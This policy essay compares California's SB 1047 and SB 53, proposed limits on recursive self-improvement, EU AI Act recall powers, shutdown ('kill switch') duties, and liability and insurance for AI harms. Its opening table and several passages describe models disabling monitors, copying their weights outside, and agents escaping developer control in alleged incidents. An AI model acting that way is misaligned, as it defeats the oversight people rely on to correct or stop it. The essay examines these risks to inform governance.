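| Tests show that a model tends to evade oversight | Yes | Assess before use; do not use if the risk is unreasonable | Follow own framework; summarise assessments | Assess; hold back if the risk is unacceptable |
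| A model disables a monitor at work | Yes, if someone notices | Report if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Report if the deception conditions hold | Reassess if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| A model copies its weights to an outside machine, but nobody is hurt | Probably not | Report on the same condition | No report, unless the deception conditions hold | Report as a serious breach |
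| The outside copy injures someone | Probably not | Unclear | Report | Report |

SB 53's reporting duty is weakest at the third stage, when recall fails. A report at the fourth stage might help doctors or the police respond to the injury, but by then the copy could already be on machines in several countries. The deception provision can produce a report earlier, while the developer can still switch the model off, but only if someone discovers the deception.

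The lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that many loss-of-control incidents may happen before anyone is hurt. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, although the company had made only 27 of those cases public. These are the attorney general's allegations, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any incident that caused no injury or catastrophic harm and involved no deception of the kind the law specifies. Yet a regulator trying to prevent the first serious escape could learn more from 80 near misses than from one report of an injury.

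A duty to report all of them would also apply after the event, but before the loss became permanent. The Code's duties to assess and contain a model start even earlier. Their weakness is that the developer has to predict how a model will behave in conditions that its tests may not reproduce. After the October cases, OpenAI said it was developing evaluations for a tendency to evade monitoring, so at least some of these tests were developed after the behaviour they were meant to predict had already occurred.

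### California's proposed cap on self-improving AI

California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state regulate how companies build models, by capping recursive self-improvement, which the Governor defined as a model designing the next model "without human input". The announcement gave no figure for the cap.

The governor's reason was that unchecked self-improvement could lead to a "loss of human visibility into and control of" AI development. For example, a model that tends to disable monitors might design a successor that has the same tendency and hides it better. If several generations appeared in a year, people would have little time to inspect each one.

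Experts who advised on the report included Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, all professors who work on technology governance. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced on 7 December, is a more specific version. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that a company could devote to recursive self-improvement and require companies to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing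 power between safety and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* called these limits "speed limits", which describes the waiting period well. If a company trains a new model every three months and immediately uses each one to build the next, it produces four generations a year. A one-month wait would reduce that to three and give testers time to examine each model before it influenced its successor. The temporary moratorium that KTVU reported the same day would be stricter than a cap.

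### Objections to the cap

The cap needs a definition of the activity it limits. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. A company could easily avoid the governor's phrase "without human input" by having an engineer approve each design. A definition that covered any AI assistance could include an agent that fixes a bug in training software, a task much like the coding tasks in OpenAI's October cases.

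Capping a share of computing power also lets larger companies use more. A 5% cap would allow 50,000 chips for a company with a million but only 5,000 for one with 100,000. A company could raise its allowance by building another data centre, without making its work safer. A fixed limit on total computing would avoid this, but would need frequent changes as chips and training methods improved.

Developers could also object that they need AI to make AI safer. An agent might design a successor that is less likely to deceive people, or find a flaw in a monitor faster than human staff could. A waiting period could keep a flawed model in use for longer. The bill could exempt safety research, but much of that research also makes models more useful, and companies would have an incentive to label as much work as possible as safety research.

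Becker said that the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, which keeps the burden off small companies but leaves others free to catch up. Some of these others publish their weights, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. If the cap slowed the leading hosted models but not their open-weight rivals, a growing share of the most capable models could be impossible to recall. The size of this effect depends on how much the rivals rely on the leaders' advances, since slower leaders might also give them less to copy.

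Supporters can point out that officials could relax an overly strict cap at the next quarterly review, whereas nobody could retrieve an escaped model. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. This difference is a reason for caution if an escape is reasonably likely and the cap would make it less likely. An unnecessary cap would still burden companies, and Becker said the cost of the independent evaluations had yet to be worked out.

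## Powers to shut down, withdraw or recall a model

A law can require developers to build a way to stop a model in advance, in case tests miss a danger or the model acts outside its developer's control. The law can also let a court or an official order the developer to stop the model. It may need both provisions, because an order achieves little if the developer can't carry it out quickly, and a developer that has the means to stop a model may refuse to use them.

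SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a shutdown switch and left shutdown orders to the courts. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a model's withdrawal or recall but doesn't require a switch. SB 53 has no shutdown provision, and California's proposals of November 2026 would add a switch and a power to order its use.

### The switch that SB 1047 required

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies, so the developer would have needed a way to stop every copy it ran, including those that only its staff used.

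Because of the early deadline, the requirement applied during the months of training, when a model may already be using software tools and no outsider has seen it. The company also had to plan for an emergency before it had customers who would complain about an interruption.

The bill required the developer to describe in detail, in a written protocol, when it would shut the model down, and to follow that protocol. The bill itself did not define "promptly" or list the emergencies that called for a shutdown. If a company's protocol promised a shutdown when its model copied itself to an outside server, the company would have broken the law by waiting to see what the copy did.

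A shutdown can also cause harm, for example if an electricity company uses a hosted model to schedule its power plants and loses access to it on a winter evening when demand is highest. The developer would therefore have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The version of 5 June 2024 had no such clause. The clause would not have excused a developer from building the ability to shut a model down, and it did not rank the danger of a shutdown against the danger of leaving the model running. A sensible developer might have warned such customers in advance, or stopped their copies last.

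### The separate duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 placed a second shutdown duty on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the company had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models" under the customer's control.

A cluster counted only if its machines had very fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so a cluster of these chips would have needed about 100,000 of them:

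10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5 chips

This duty could reach copies that the developer did not control. If a customer downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on a covered cluster, the operator could shut that copy down even though the developer could not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes the duty as covering only resources used to train a covered model, but the final text also covered resources used to run models.

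It would still have missed most downloaded copies, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would fit in the memory of about nine H100 chips. A criminal could rent a dozen chips from a small provider, or buy them, without using a covered cluster.

The bill also did not define how much computing was "sufficient to train a covered model". Ten thousand H100 chips are enough if the customer keeps them for eight months, but not if the customer keeps them for only a week. The bill required operators to be able to shut down models but did not specify when they had to do so. An operator might have acted at a developer's request or under a court order, but the bill did not require it to monitor its machines for dangerous models.

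### How the duty came to cover only controlled copies

The limit to copies "controlled by a developer" took shape over about four months in 2024:

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 8 April | The model and all copies and derivatives held by any "person" |
| 5 June | Copies and derivatives held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for models under standard public licences |
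| Committee amendments for 18 June | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled |
| Final text, August | Training, and the model and derivatives the developer controlled |

The April version of the California Legislature's bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Every computer is in some person's possession, so on a literal reading the developer of an open-weight model would have had to be able to stop copies worldwide. The developer could have done so only by building a remote switch into the model, and anyone with the weights could have run them with software that ignored the switch.

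At that stage, a developer was exempt from the duty if it determined that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A developer that could make that determination therefore had a lawful way to publish the model's weights, but a developer whose model was dangerous did not.

Supporters said they had never meant the shutdown provision to be read literally. In Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report from before the June amendments, the bill's author said it applied only to models in the developer's possession. Thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, also treated the June change as clarifying the bill's original intent.

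According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, open-source developers still worried that only the developers of closed models could carry out a full shutdown. The California Legislature responded on 5 June by replacing "a person" with the original developer or a cluster operator. It also excluded models received under a licence granted without discretion or separate negotiation. An ordinary open-source licence fits that description, because anyone may accept its terms. Without the exclusion, a downloaded copy running on a large cluster would still have been in a cluster operator's possession.

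The California Chamber of Commerce called the exception hard to interpret and insufficient. It argued that developers might still be liable for uses they could not control, and that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then replaced the exception with a simpler rule that covered only derivatives the developer controlled. It explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

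The same amendments abolished the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. The duty therefore applied to fewer copies but more models, because every developer of a covered model now had to be able to shut it down, even if the developer believed it was harmless. By August, the legislature had also applied the condition about control to the covered model itself.

### What the limit left out

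The limit has a practical justification. Developers cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, so a law requiring them to do so would in effect have banned open-weight release of covered models.

But the limit also meant that a developer could give up its ability to recall a model without breaching the shutdown duty. A company could build a shutdown switch before training, keep it working for a year, and then publish the weights. It would still comply because it could stop every copy it controlled, even though copies held by others could keep running.

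SB 1047 addressed that choice through its release ban. The shutdown duty itself imposed no extra condition, such as a longer test period, on a developer about to make its shutdown switch largely useless.

The final text also did not define "controlled". The April and June versions expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", which covered rented servers, but the final version dropped those words. Rented servers would probably still have counted, since the developer can start and stop its software on them. A harder case is a hospital group that runs a copy on its own machines under a contract to delete it on request. The bill required the developer to be able to shut the model down, and here the developer has a legal right to stop the copy but no technical means of doing so.

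The shutdown duty would clearly not have applied to stolen copies, because they are outside the developer's control. The bill relied instead on its security rules to prevent theft and on its 72-hour reporting requirement if a theft occurred.

### What a court could have ordered

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have expressly let a court order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The August amendments removed both from the list of remedies. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change brought the bill closer to existing California law. Under that law, a court grants an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

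A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown, because the final text allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) noted that a court could act before a critical harm occurred, for instance by making a developer fix an egregious vulnerability before selling further access. Most fines, however, required actual harm or an imminent threat.

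For a hosted model, deletion is a much harsher remedy than shutdown. The developer can restart a stopped model within hours if the alarm was false, but replacing a deleted one could mean repeating a training run that cost more than $100 million. For an open-weight model, deletion would have had almost no effect, because the developer could have quickly downloaded the model again.

The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown on their own. Courts can sometimes act within a day, but the Attorney General would first have had to learn of the danger, find a violation of the law and persuade a judge.

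### The disclosure that SB 53 dropped

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that SB 53 require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control after a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only" and that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require developers to maintain that ability.

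Even this small duty could have been useful. If a company had published that it needed two days to stop all copies of its model, business customers and state officials could have asked why. Officials would also have known before an emergency which companies could respond quickly.

For open-weight models, though, the answer might have misled people. The question covered only models under the developer's control, so a company with 400 copies on its own servers could truthfully have answered yes while thousands of other people ran the same model. It would have been better to ask what share of all known working copies the developer could stop.

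The enacted law does not include the requirement. A large developer might still promise a shutdown in the part of its framework about critical safety incidents, and would then have to keep that promise. But the law does not require a developer to be able to stop its model quickly, or to disclose that it cannot.

California can still ask a court to order changes at a company, as the attorney general did in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. But SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, so a company that a court orders to stop its model may never have practised doing so.

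### The European Commission's power under Article 93

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting mainly through the AI Office, request three kinds of measures from the provider of a general-purpose model, where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and EU representatives;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if the AI Office's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one at EU level;
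- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The article attaches the condition about serious concern to the second item but not the third, so on its wording the Commission could order a recall without first completing an evaluation. It would still have to respect proportionality, a general principle of EU law, and would struggle to justify a recall where an extra safeguard would be enough.

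Although the article calls these "requests", a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can act before anyone is hurt. A warning from its panel of scientific experts could prompt an evaluation, and the AI Office may then open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

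Providers have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. They can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but doing so does not automatically suspend it. An unsafe model could therefore stay off the market during a lawsuit lasting several years.

The Act defines withdrawal as a measure aiming to prevent a product in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. It defines recall as a measure aiming to get a product back from those who already have it, take it out of service or disable its use.

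These definitions fit software models poorly. They refer to AI systems, which are finished products built on models, but Article 93 applies the same terms to the models themselves. The definition of recall covers systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition arguably doesn't cover a hobbyist's downloaded copy.

Both definitions also depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. If a provider deletes its download page, asks other sites to remove their copies and emails every business known to use the model, it has arguably recalled the model in the legal sense, even if most copies keep working.

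Such a recall would have some effect. A European bank that had built a product on the model would probably stop using it, because the bank is easy to identify and answers to its own regulators. Large repositories would probably remove the files, which would make new copies harder to find. National authorities also have powers over products built on the model. These measures would not stop someone who had already saved the files and intended to misuse them.

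The Commission's power over hosted models also extends only to the EU market, so a provider could satisfy an order by blocking European users while serving everyone else. That might be enough for a model that breached European documentation rules, but it would give Europeans little protection from a pathogen that someone outside the EU had made with the model's help. By contrast, SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as covering every copy the developer controlled, wherever it was.

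The Commission does not appear to have ordered any provider to withdraw or recall a model since it gained this power in August 2026. The power might be most useful before an open release. If the early notice that Recital 112 encourages revealed a serious danger, restricting the model then could keep its weights from the public, although the provider might argue that the article does not apply to a model it has not yet put on the market.

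### Newsom's order and the November report

In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang reported on 18 September 2026 that Newsom was reviving parts of SB 1047, including its "kill switch". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) described the order more cautiously. Executive Order N-9-26 asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits, but did not require a shutoff.

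The experts' report followed two months later. According to the Governor of California's summary, it proposed requiring companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The first part resembles SB 1047's duty but requires more proof. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A demonstration could reveal problems that a review of a written plan would miss, such as a forgotten backup service that restarts the model automatically. SB 1047 would have relied mostly on a yearly audit to check that developers could shut their models down.

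The state's emergency power would apply when companies refused to contain a system themselves, so it would matter mainly in disputes, such as when a company thought an incident was minor and officials disagreed. It would not have helped in the breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but did not know what they were doing.

Officials also need to know about an incident before they can order a shutdown. The report recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that companies must report. Without the wider range, the state could have a strong shutdown power and still not hear about an escape that injured nobody.

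The recommendations, as the governor summarised them, do not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. A shutdown order to a developer could stop only the copies it runs and presumably the downloads it offers, so it would not shut down copies of an open-weight model that others had already downloaded. Lawmakers could extend the power to cloud companies, as SB 1047's cluster duty did, but would need a much lower size threshold to reach most downloaded copies. An order would also be hard to enforce against a developer abroad, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

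#### Who should review an emergency order

Under SB 1047, a judge would have considered the evidence before ordering a company to stop its model. An official's order could take effect before a judge considered the evidence, which saves time but increases the cost of a mistake. A company earning $10 billion a year from one model would lose about $27 million in revenue for each day of a mistaken shutdown. Its customers could lose more, especially if they had no substitute.

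The governor's summary leaves open who would declare an emergency, what evidence that person would need, and how soon a company could go to court. These details would largely determine whether the power was a narrow safeguard or a general means of controlling AI companies. A company might fear that officials would use the power as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors halt dangerous surface mining immediately, without a hearing first, partly because mine operators could get a prompt review afterwards. A California statute could similarly let an official order a model shut down immediately, but have the order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

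This arrangement suits hosted models because the company can restart the model if the judge finds no danger, and will have lost a few days of business. Waiting for a full hearing could be worse. If the model was copying its weights to outside servers, for example, the judge's order might come too late to stop every copy.

An order delaying an open-weight release is reversible too, since the company can publish the weights later. Lawmakers might therefore accept weaker evidence for a short delay than for shutting down a service that hospitals already rely on.

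Governor-elect Becerra has said he wants to put "real shutdown authority into law", which would go further than the emergency shutdown plans in the December bills.

### One dangerous model, released in two ways

Suppose that, six months after release, a Californian company's model turns out to guide novices through making a nerve agent. The company runs 400 copies to serve its customers, 300 in its own data centres and 100 on a very large rented cluster.

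If the model is hosted, these 400 are the only working copies. If the company has also published the weights, suppose that other people run another 5,000:

- 50 belong to customers renting enough of a very large cluster to train a covered model;
- 2,000 belong to businesses in the EU;
- 2,950 are on other machines around the world.

The table assumes that SB 1047 had become law and that California adopted the November proposal as the governor summarised it.

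| Power | Hosted model: 400 copies | Open-weight model: 5,400 copies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, developer's shutdown | All 400 | The developer's 400 |
| SB 1047, cluster shutdown | The 100 on the cluster | Those 100, and the 50 run by other large customers |
| SB 53 | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European access to all 400 | European access to the 400, official downloads in the EU, and perhaps many of the 2,000 business copies |
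| California's November 2026 proposal | All 400, if the company refuses to act | Probably only the developer's 400 |

The company could end the danger from the hosted model that day by shutting it down, though users would still know any instructions the model had already given them. SB 53 would not stop the company from doing so, but it would not give the state any way to force a shutdown.

A full shutdown would stop 400 of the open-weight model's 5,400 copies, or about 7%. If the cluster operators also stopped their customers' 50 copies and all 2,000 European businesses obeyed a recall, the total stopped would reach 2,450, or about 45%. The danger would fall by much less than 45%, because people who would obey are less likely than other users to make a nerve agent.

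Until a company publishes a model's weights, a shutdown order could reach every copy. Officials would need evidence of the danger before then, but under SB 53 they might not see the company's risk summary until release day.

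## Penalties and damages after harm

After an AI model causes harm, the state can fine the developer, and victims can sue under tort law for compensation for wrongful injury. The prospect of fines and damages also gives developers a reason to be careful beforehand. Whether that reason is strong enough for a legislature to rely on depends on the kind of harm.

### When liability is enough

The legal economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities: making people pay for harm, and regulating their conduct beforehand. The choice turns on four factors:

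- whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- whether victims would sue;
- how much each system costs to run.

Frontier developers know far more about their models than any official does. This favours liability over regulation, because a developer can choose the best precautions itself, whereas a regulator might order the wrong ones. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. The threat of a lawsuit does little to make a developer guard against a danger it has not thought of.

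Ability to pay favours regulation when the harm could exceed everything a company owns.

The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is another reason to favour regulation. Victims of a nerve-agent attack may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used, especially if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. If victims could trace only one in four harms of $500 million to the developer, it would pay an average of $125 million per harm. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by four in successful cases, but nobody knows what share of AI harms would go untraced.

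Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check careful companies too. But the saving is smaller than it looks. According to Ball, victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Regulating frontier AI is also fairly cheap per model, because few companies build such models.

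Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Catastrophic AI harm looks much more like those hazards than a typical accident. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators make mistakes when they lack knowledge, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

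### SB 1047's fines and damages

Under California's SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought the main fines only if a developer's violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. A developer that skipped its tests without endangering anyone could have faced a court order, but not this fine.

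The maximum fine would have depended on the cost of training, not on the damage. A developer that spent $100 million on training would have faced a fine of at most $10 million for a first violation, whether it caused $5 million or $5 billion in damage.

The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish especially bad conduct. The bill did not cap damages, so for a large harm they would have been a much greater threat than the fine. It did not explain how the state would pass the money on to victims, but victims could still have sued under other laws.

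Two clauses would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. One would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. The other would have required courts to make affiliated companies pay too if the group had set up its corporate structure to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure hindered recovery. For example, this clause could have applied if a developer had placed its model in a subsidiary with only $5 million and the model then caused $500 million of damage.

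Operators of computing clusters faced much smaller fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

### SB 53's fines

SB 53 has no damages clause. Under the text in AGORA, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine.

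Under SB 53, California can fine a company for ignoring its safety framework before anyone is hurt. SB 1047's main fines would often have come later. But SB 53's fines apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law without facing a civil penalty under it.

As enacted, SB 53 retains little of the liability provisions that Winshell described California as trading away. It contains no duty of reasonable care, no punitive damages and no rule on shell companies. One of its findings is that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but this does not create a duty.

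The law preserves victims' rights under other laws, and its disclosure rules may help them in court. To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A published risk summary could show that the company had foreseen it, and evidence that the company broke a promise in its framework could help show that it was careless.

New York also reduced its fines. Amendments to the RAISE Act as first signed lowered the maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

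### Fines and compensation in the EU

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so only if the provider broke its duties intentionally or negligently, withheld information, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a measure the Commission requested. It can impose the fine even if no harm has occurred, and the money does not go to victims.

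In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover compensation. Victims would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

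The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A criminal's part in causing the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed.

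The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes, so electricity companies could not use it to claim for a wrecked power grid. They would have to claim under a contract or national law.

Free and open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights for research would probably be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells could be liable for that product. A business can also give software away as part of its commercial activity, so an AI company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might be liable.

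The rules on updates also favour open-weight developers. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control, but it is generally not liable for damage that results from the owner not installing a supplied update. A developer that has published its weights would therefore generally only need to offer a corrected version. As a result, the directive requires more after release from developers that can still correct their models than from those that have made correction impossible.

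### Comparing the fines with the harm

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $100 million on computing to train a model, which then causes $500 million of damage. Suppose also that every law in the table applies and that the company has broken each one.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation | $10 million | 2% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $30 million | 6% |
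| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act as first signed, first violation | $10 million | 2% |
| RAISE Act as amended, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% |
| EU AI Act | $60 million | 12% |

A company might commit several violations of SB 53 in one episode, but it would take 500 maximum fines of $1 million each to equal the damage. This company brings in $1 million of revenue in less than five hours.

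None of these fines would give the company enough reason to prevent the harm if it expected to pay nothing else. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would reduce the chance of the accident from 2% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth buying, because it prevents an average of $7.5 million of damage:

(2% − 0.5%) × $500 million = $7.5 million

The safeguard would save the company only $150,000 in expected fines under SB 1047, $15,000 under SB 53 and $900,000 under the AI Act. It would be worth its price to the company only if the company expected to pay full damages.

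Fines can still work well for duties that cost little to meet. Sending an incident report is much cheaper than paying a $1 million fine, and a public lawsuit over a false safety claim could drive away a company's customers.

### The case for correcting mistakes afterwards

Supporters of "permissionless innovation", a phrase associated with the policy analyst Adam Thierer, think people should generally be free to try new technologies and the law should deal with harms as they appear. Ball makes part of this case, arguing that judge-made law can adapt to harms that have happened, which is often better than politicians legislating against hypothetical ones.

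Rules made in advance also burden harmless models. If a law required $20 million of extra testing for each of 100 models, and only one would have caused a $500 million accident, society would spend $2 billion to prevent that accident. It might also lose useful medicines or software that the delayed models would have helped create. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited.

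Advocates of resilience put more weight on helping society withstand misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, favour strengthening defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch scams however they were written. Such defences are especially useful against misuse of open-weight models, because California cannot recall a model that a foreign company has already published. A rule that binds only Californian developers does not protect a hospital from models developed elsewhere, but repairing a flaw in the hospital's software makes it safer from every model that could exploit that flaw.

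These arguments are persuasive for harms that are modest, traceable and possible to compensate. In the testing example, the conclusion reverses if the accident would cost $20 billion, because spending $2 billion to prevent it would then be worthwhile. Resilience also takes preparation, such as repairing a hospital's software before an attack, and someone has to pay for that work. Liability will not raise the money if developers expect to escape most of the cost of an accident.

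### Companies that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines a person or company as "judgment proof" if they cannot pay everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible debt of $100,000 as if it were only $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

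The effect on safety spending follows from a simple calculation. Let x be the amount spent on safety and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. The best amount for society is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × harm

A company that must pay for any accident it causes does the same calculation, but if its assets are smaller than the harm, it uses the value of its assets instead of the harm. Suppose an accident would cost $40 billion and its chance is 10% divided by (1 + x), where x is safety spending in millions of dollars. The socially optimal spending would be about $62 million, which would reduce the chance to 0.16%.

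| Company's assets | Spending if it always pays for harm | Spending if it pays only when careless |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $62 million | $62 million |
| $20 billion | $44 million | $62 million |
| $5 billion | $21 million | $21 million |

The middle column shows strict liability, under which a company pays no matter how careful it was. The last column shows negligence, assuming that courts require exactly $62 million of care and never make mistakes. A company that takes that much care owes nothing, so the one with $20 billion has good reason to spend the $62 million. For the company with $5 billion, avoiding liability is not enough reason to spend that much, and the chance of an accident rises to 0.45%.

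These results lend some support to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which was closer to negligence than to strict liability. But the duty could have done little to influence a company with few assets and a very dangerous model. A release ban or an inspector would have restrained such a company better than the threat of a court judgment.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers damages of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. A judgment of that size would not make Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon insolvent, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it might bankrupt smaller frontier developers.

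Trout thinks that limited assets distort large companies' decisions less than other problems do. Companies are racing for market share, founders tend to be overconfident, and a developer that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. A rich company may therefore take too little care even if it could pay for the damage from an accident.

Damages for larger harms could exceed any company's assets. If an engineered pandemic killed 100,000 people and courts valued each death at $10 million, the damages would be $1 trillion. The company's value would probably collapse after such an event, so claimants might be able to collect much less than it was worth before.

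### Insurance

Insurance could increase the money available to victims and make developers more careful. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge it more for riskier conduct, or refuse to cover it. But companies with limited assets have little reason to buy enough insurance, as Shavell showed. If a company with $5 billion in assets bought $40 billion of cover, seven-eighths of its premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear.

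According to Trout, ordinary insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim. This leaves the economy largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance underwriting company, proposes a narrow legal requirement for major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. A company could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, since it would still bear the risk. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout used nuclear power as a precedent. US nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, in return for a limit on their liability.

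Compulsory insurance may make a developer less careful, because someone else will pay for the harm, if the insurer cannot see how carefully the developer trains and tests its models. Insurers also find it hard to price this risk because they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among others, to afford or even find insurance.

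The insurer would also need to inspect an open-weight model before release, because raising the premium afterwards would affect only the developer's next model.

### Punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm related to a possible disaster too large for any company or insurer to cover. These damages would make developers pay for the risk of that disaster.

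For example, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion. If the same conduct also had a 10% chance of causing a smaller, related accident, punitive damages of $10 billion for the smaller one would make the company face that cost:

10% × $10 billion = $1 billion

A court would have to estimate both probabilities with very little evidence. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, the punitive award would also be 200 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above a single-digit ratio to ordinary damages would be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which Trout also wrote, argues that the proposal may violate the constitutional right to due process and would send developers an indirect and unreliable signal.

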